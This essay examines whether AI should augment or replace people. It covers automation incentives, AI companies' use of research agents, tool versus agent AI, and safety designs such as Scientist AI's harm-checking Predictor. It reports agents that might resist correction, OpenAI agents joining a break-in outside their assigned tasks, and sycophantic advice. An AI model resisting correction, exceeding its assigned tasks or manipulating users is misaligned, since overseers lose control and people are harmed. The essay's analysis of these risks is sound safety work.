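If an AI answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, a perfect partner could correct the other 20. If it answers 98 correctly, a partner could correct at most two, and would cancel that benefit by overruling two correct answers. On a fixed task, a stronger AI therefore leaves people less to add and requires better judgement from them. According to The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026), tools that try and fail to automate a task completely also make bad tools for collaboration, because they interfere with the expertise of the person who has to catch their errors.

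AI already does far more in mathematics than help with routine work. In November 2026, AI was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026). The model constructed spaces that can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly, and the proof-checking language Lean confirmed the main result. Few mathematicians could expect to improve such a system's answers by overruling it.

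Research without a proof checker has gone less well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two of Anthropic's models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

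That last weakness gives people an obvious job, which is to recognise better work when the model cannot. The result shows room for synergy, but Epoch AI compared the models with a standard for staff and did not test whether an employee working with a model would do better than either alone.

Ross King, who built the robot scientist Adam, argues in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) that machines can already automate the individual components of science. He still rates people higher at practical laboratory knowledge, moral responsibility and choosing questions that are both important and solvable. People could move to such work as AI takes over the rest, and they would stay useful as long as they did some valuable work better than AI. But if AI companies build AGI as they describe it, little intellectual work of that kind would remain.

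### Incentives to replace people

Companies might automate work even where people and AI would do it better together. One reason, the Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues in his 2022 essay *The Turing Trap*, is that developers who aim to match human abilities build machines that can replace workers. Workers then lose bargaining power, while wealth and political influence pass to the people who control the machines, and those who have lost out no longer have the power to change the arrangement. Augmenting workers avoids this trap because people who remain indispensable can insist on a share of what they help to produce.

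Brynjolfsson thinks several groups have too strong an incentive to automate. Engineers like to use human performance as a benchmark, managers find it easier to put a machine into an existing job than to redesign the work, and the US taxes wages more heavily than capital. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, quotes him as saying that automation and augmentation can both be profitable, but that technologists, managers and entrepreneurs put too much emphasis on automation. A company acting in its own interest could therefore fall into the trap, since much of the harm falls on other people.

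In their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson use history to argue that new technology does not raise wages automatically, because the people who control it choose what it is for. In Britain's early textile factories, output grew quickly while workers' real wages barely rose for decades. Wages improved later in the nineteenth century, when new industries created new kinds of work and workers gained political power. In a statement for the US Senate, Acemoglu named automation as the most important cause of the rise in American inequality since 1980. This evidence is about earlier machines and software, so it cannot show what language models will do.

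*Building Pro-Worker Artificial Intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) argues that AI that helps workers gets too little investment because of misaligned incentives, a tendency to stay on an established path and a "pervasive pro-automation ideology". Its proposed remedies include tax reform, antitrust enforcement and public investment in health care and education.

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that nobody can tell in advance which technologies are "pro-worker". The paper defines them as technologies that make human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. But expertise commands high pay partly because it is scarce, and a tool that spreads expertise makes it less scarce. Gans compares such tools to education. Universal literacy reduced the advantage of the few who could already read, but nobody calls it bad for workers. He would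 rather start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution.

His objection weakens the economic case for augmentation. A tool that lets a nurse do part of a doctor's job augments the nurse but may lower the doctor's pay, so helping people do a task better does not guarantee that workers as a group gain. The objection weakens Brynjolfsson's argument less, because that argument depends more on whether employers need people at all than on whether a particular tool raises a particular wage.

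### Whether AI companies still need their own researchers

AI companies' own research is a good place to look for signs that AI is replacing people. Their staff know the tools well, much of the work is programming, which AI agents are good at, and the companies have strong reasons to speed up the research.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, which is a reason for caution given Epoch AI's findings on how models judge their own output. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says the trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor, but that the company has not reached that point.

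Google DeepMind's figures suggest a larger role for people. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory had not seen its AI progress speed up significantly. Its percentage cannot be compared directly with Anthropic's, because a person who corrects one line counts as contributing to a code change, while leading a project is a much larger role.

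OpenAI's figures, published in November, are the most informative about change over time. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the share agents completed without human intervention rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for watching training runs for problems to 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models.

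OpenAI had published other signs of human involvement in September. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Very little of the agents' output was high-level planning. But OpenAI estimated that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. Several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix their experiments had seen attendance fall, and one had stopped its sessions to work on other improvements.

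EconoTimes also reports that the median OpenAI researcher, when asked a hypothetical question, would have given up 40 per cent of the team's headcount to keep the coding agents. This shows how much the researchers value the agents, and how a tool that augments one researcher can reduce the need for another.

People therefore remain involved, but by OpenAI's measure, the share of work that agents finish without human intervention has risen quickly. None of the companies compares researchers using agents with agents alone, a comparison needed to show synergy. The interventions suggest that people add something, though a researcher may step in where the agent would have succeeded anyway. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher by 2028 would still leave people supervising, but that would not in itself show that people and AI do better together than AI alone.

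### Agents designed for collaboration

Economist Gabriel Unger of Stanford and computer scientist Arvind Narayanan of Princeton reply in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (2026) that researchers have put too little work into the technical problems of collaboration. They accept that automation is sometimes good, but reject the idea that AI has an internal logic that leads to it. They argue that computer science lacks a programme for building anything else.

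Unger and Narayanan first propose "white-box agents", which would show their sources, assumptions, methods and uncertainties so that a person could step in before the work was finished. To build them, developers would need records of how people do a job as well as the results. A model trained on a thousand finished Renaissance paintings might produce a new one, but it could not show the sketches and revisions that lead to such a painting. Programming is unusual because public code repositories preserve the history of the work. They think programmers would find coding agents dystopian if the agents produced only finished programs with no readable source code, and that such agents would replace programmers instead of amplifying their abilities.

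Another problem they raise is speed. If a colleague left the room for 20 minutes after every question, they write, the exchange would be delegation at best. An agent that works for hours before reporting back has the same problem, however good its answer is.

The proposal addresses a weakness in the medical studies, where doctors saw an answer but often could not tell whether to trust it. Explanations do not always solve this. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when its answers came with explanations, but Campagner and colleagues cite research showing that a persuasive explanation can make people accept a wrong answer. Seeing the agent's uncertainty and sources may help a reviewer more than reading a fluent defence of its conclusion.

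Programming is also less reassuring about whether people will stay involved than Unger and Narayanan suggest. People can inspect an agent's work better in programming than in any other field, yet agents now finish many programming tasks without them. The records that would make an agent easier to follow can also train it to do the job alone. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies are already collecting such records from other professions for that purpose, and that Meta is studying its own employees. White-box design would make it easier for people to stay involved, but employers would still have to want them involved.

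Unger and Narayanan hope to create that demand through the market, and they report that a small but growing number of businesses are turning to collaboration after disappointing attempts at automation. These businesses will keep people involved only while this improves the work or reduces risk enough to justify the extra time. But the essayist Gwern Branwen expects agents to outcompete tools that wait for a person to act.

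## Is AI with less autonomy safer?

If agents are worth more to buyers than tools, people who want AI with less autonomy need a reason to give up some of that value, and their main reason is safety.

An agent chooses actions that it predicts will bring about some outcome. Whatever the outcome, the agent is more likely to reach it if it keeps running, keeps its present goal and gains more money, computing power or access to other machines. An agent that manages investments, for example, cannot earn anything after its owner switches it off. So if a capable agent's goal differs even slightly from what its developers intended, it has a reason to resist correction. A system that pursues no goals of its own in the world has less reason to resist. It also gives its answers to a person, so a bad answer does harm only if someone decides to act on it.

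The absence of goals and the need for human approval are separate protections. A companion chatbot trained to keep people talking can only produce words, but its training may have given it something like a goal. A filter that blocks suspicious card payments acts without anyone's approval, but it makes no plans that a correction could disrupt.

The concern about agents has practical support. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that hundreds of OpenAI agents had joined the July break-in at Hugging Face, some after recognising that it lay outside their assigned tasks (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, considers such autonomous action the central threat from AI, according to The Korea Times (*'We're losing control,' says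 AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio*, 2026).

### Tool AI and agent AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for tool AI, which answers or advises and leaves action to people. He was criticising the institute, which worked on making future AI friendly to people, and thought it had neglected a safer option. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver can follow that route, change the settings or ignore it.

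As Karnofsky defines them, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some result, but the tool then explains the action to a person, whereas the agent carries it out. *Tools versus agents*, a forum post about these definitions, describes an AI asked to prevent human suffering. It produces two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. A person reading the plans would reject the first, but an agent might carry it out. Programmers could separate calculation from execution in almost all the software Karnofsky knew, so he thought people should expect AGI to work as a tool by default.

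Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that the phrase "just make suggestions" does not specify a design. A plan may rest on billions of calculations, so designers have to give the system a rule for choosing what to tell the user. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is near and certain, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which ends the disease at no cost. A rule that favours whatever makes the user happy could also go wrong, for instance if the system talked people into taking drugs.

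Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. If a system recommended a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as promised. Biologists could test the protein in a laboratory, but many plans, such as a reform of the banking system, cannot be tried safely. He argued that the safety of tools is far from obvious, and that building a safe one would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent. He did not conclude that tools are useless or no safer than agents.

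For about two years after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, Karnofsky seemed right to expect that companies would build AI as tools by default, because the most capable general systems did little more than answer questions. That expectation has failed since 2025, as companies have sold agents for programming and office work. Yudkowsky had predicted this better, pointing out in 2012 that most software acts without waiting for a user's approval, as when a car adjusts its own fuel mix. But Karnofsky could still be right that tools are safer.

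Chatbots' behavior gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry about advice. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite research on sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell people what they want to hear, which can lead them to endorse a vulnerable user's dangerous beliefs. Sycophancy is much milder than the manipulation Yudkowsky described, but it happens in systems that only give advice, and their developers did not intend it.

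In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen gives an economic reason and a technical one for expecting agents to displace tools. The economic reason is that people slow machines down. If human checking takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed of the whole process. A high-frequency trading firm that kept people checking its decisions would lose to one that did not. Branwen also describes chess contests between people assisted by computers. Players went from choosing moves to choosing among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

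The spread of agents since 2025 is good evidence for this argument, because companies are paying for agents when they could have kept buying chatbots. But sales reflect what agents are worth to their buyers, who do not bear all of the risk. When an agent breaks into another company's computers, that company suffers part of the harm. The market could therefore favour agents even if society would be better off with tools. Branwen accepts that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure to adopt them to continue.

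Branwen argues on technical grounds that acting helps a system learn. An image classifier that has seen 99 photos of dogs and one of a cat learns little from another dog, so it would improve faster if it could select more cat photos to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players. It went from professional to superhuman strength only when it played against itself and could explore positions missing from its human examples. Branwen adds that an agent can always match a tool by choosing only to answer, provided it has learned when acting is unhelpful.

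Recent progress supports the claim about training. Developers have made language models much better at mathematics and programming through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. But AlphaGo acted only on a Go board, and a model can practise on proofs and programs inside a closed test environment and then work as an adviser with no power to act outside it. Some of the useful actions Branwen lists are choices inside a model's own computation, such as which parts of a text to concentrate on, and every chatbot makes those. The argument shows that capable systems need to act somewhere while they learn, but not that they need autonomy in use.

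Training by reward creates a problem for tool AI because it is one way a model could acquire unintended goals. If a model trained this way only gave advice, the need for human approval would still offer protection, but its developers could no longer assume that it had no goals.

### Three designs

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed getting the abilities of a superintelligence from many separate services instead of one general agent. Under this proposal, called Comprehensive AI Services, each service has a bounded task, a budget and a deadline, and stops when it has delivered its result. To plan a hospital, one service might draft designs, another estimate costs and another look for fire hazards, while people choose among the results. Other services would develop new AI, so the collection could keep improving without any single system that improves itself or has a lasting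 goal.

The main objection is that general agents may work better. Drexler expected specialised services to have the economic advantage, but the industry has built general models that can draft a design, estimate its cost and check it for hazards in one session, without passing work between systems. Companies do split large jobs among several AI agents, which slightly resembles his proposal, but the agents are often all copies of one general model. Copies are likely to share faults, which makes them poor checks on each other. Drexler's rules about budgets and deadlines are still useful, since developers can apply them to a general model.

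In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, which is intended to have no goals. They trace the danger to how developers train current models. A model that learns to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding it for answers that people like teaches it to influence people.

Their design combines an Explainer, which generates statements that could account for the evidence, with a Predictor, which estimates how probable each statement is. If the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, the Explainer might generate a sketch of a proof, and the Predictor would assess it along with any alternatives before estimating the probability that the conjecture holds. The training data distinguish "someone wrote that X" from "X is true", so that the Predictor learns to explain what people write instead of repeating it. The Predictor is meant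 to estimate the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability of a claim given the data and a set of starting assumptions.

Developers never reward the Predictor for what happens after it answers. Suppose it forecast that a bank would fail, and the bank then failed because the forecast made customers panic. Training would not reward the Predictor for that outcome, so it would not encourage self-fulfilling forecasts.

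The Predictor could also check an agent's proposed actions. It would estimate how much each action raised the odds of a particular harm compared with not acting, and separate software would block the action if the increase passed a threshold. For example, an action that raised the chance of a serious data leak from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 would multiply the odds by about ten.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. A Predictor is dangerous if it is likely to cause serious harm even behind such a check. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, in any group with the same score on the training objective. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require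 many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such coordination.

The proof depends on those two estimates, which still need experimental support. Bengio and colleagues also specify what the software that labels the training data must achieve, but do not supply a finished algorithm for it. LawZero is the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI. Its *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the result a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them.

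The strongest objection to Scientist AI is that a short program could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly querying it for the action most likely to achieve some goal and carrying out that action. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantee does not cover agents built on top of the Predictor, and LawZero is already researching such extensions. LawZero wants to keep any agency in separate code that people can audit. That could work well if the operator is careful, but nothing would prevent a careless operator from removing the checks.

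LawZero started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In July 2026 it announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating the main parts of its system, Scientist AI. In September 2026 it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to CAN$300 million. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published that November, gives 2027 as the planned date for demonstrating the first working products, so Scientist AI is still mostly theoretical.

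The physicist Anthony Aguirre leads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. A self-driving car is autonomous but does only one kind of task, while a chatbot can be general and intelligent but still depend on a person to act. Aguirre wants governments to allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these properties, with suitable safeguards, and to stop developers from building systems that combine all three.

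Aguirre proposes a legal cap on computing power, starting at 10^27 operations to train a model and 10^20 operations per second to run it. He also proposes strict liability for systems that combine the three properties, so that developers would have to pay for any harm even if nobody could prove they had been careless. Suleyman's promise to limit autonomy binds only Microsoft, but Aguirre's rules would also bind its competitors, which makes them a more direct answer to Branwen's economic argument than Drexler's design or Bengio's.

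The main objection to a cap on computing power is that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a fixed cap becomes weaker every year, and they can add autonomy to a model after training. A cap would also need international agreement, because a country that refused it could overtake the others. Strict liability deters harms that a company can pay for, but it is a weaker deterrent against a catastrophe far larger than the company's assets, because the company could not fully compensate the victims.

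### Cyborgism and automated alignment research

*Cyborgism*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, applies augmentation to alignment research. It recommends working with base models, language models trained to continue a text but not yet turned into assistants. A researcher writes the beginning of an argument, and the model generates several continuations, which the software displays as branches of a tree. The researcher picks a promising branch, edits it and asks for more continuations from there. If the argument fails, the researcher returns to an earlier fork and tries another branch.

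Kees and janus thought working with a model in this way was safer than building automated researchers because the person still sets the goals and does the long-term planning. The model contributes ideas the person might not have had. An automated alignment researcher would have to work on a long project by itself, so people would need to trust its alignment before it had helped them solve the alignment problem. Kees and janus also worried that their methods would speed up AI capabilities, since a technique that helps someone think about alignment could equally help someone design a more powerful model. OpenAI's plan for an automated researcher has the same drawback on a larger scale.

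By 2026 OpenAI had made substantial progress toward the kind of autonomous AI researcher that Kees and janus wanted to avoid, and it hoped to use one for alignment too. Its agents already finish some research tasks of several hours without help, but they do little high-level planning. People therefore still do the long-term planning, as in cyborgism, but they see much less of the reasoning behind each result. They have to search finished work for bad steps that they could have noticed earlier if they had chosen every branch themselves.

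Having a person steer every paragraph a model writes seems needlessly slow when a test can separate good results from bad ones. Cyborgism looks more useful where no such test exists and someone has to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The models in Epoch AI's trials were weak at that kind of judgment.

### Risks that remain without autonomy

A system without goals can still help a dangerous user. Someone planning a cyberattack could ask an honest predictor which method was most likely to succeed. The operator can set the system to withhold such answers, but that does not help when the operator is the attacker. Bengio and colleagues leave deliberate misuse outside their safety argument. Less autonomy does make some attacks harder, because the attacker has to carry out steps that a group of agents could otherwise have done.

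Power could also concentrate in the hands of whoever controls the best adviser. Branwen quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI that only answered questions could give its operator a decisive strategic advantage. A government with such a system could out-plan its rivals and its own opposition. It would still need officials and soldiers to carry out the plans, and they could refuse, which is an advantage of tools over obedient agents. But the government could ask the system how to persuade those people or manage without them.

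Human approval gives little protection when people cannot check what they are approving. Doctors in the medical studies often could not tell when to overrule much simpler systems. Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's point that a summary of a plan may leave out a drawback that matters to people, or make the plan look as attractive as possible. People are also likely to check a system less as they come to trust it more, and they have good reason to trust one that is nearly always right.

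Even Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a safe tool, has effects that no user approves. Each driver accepts the route that looks quickest, but Branwen notes that when enough drivers do this, they can make traffic much worse for an entire area. Drivers can judge whether their own route looks sensible, but they cannot see the routes the program suggests to thousands of others.
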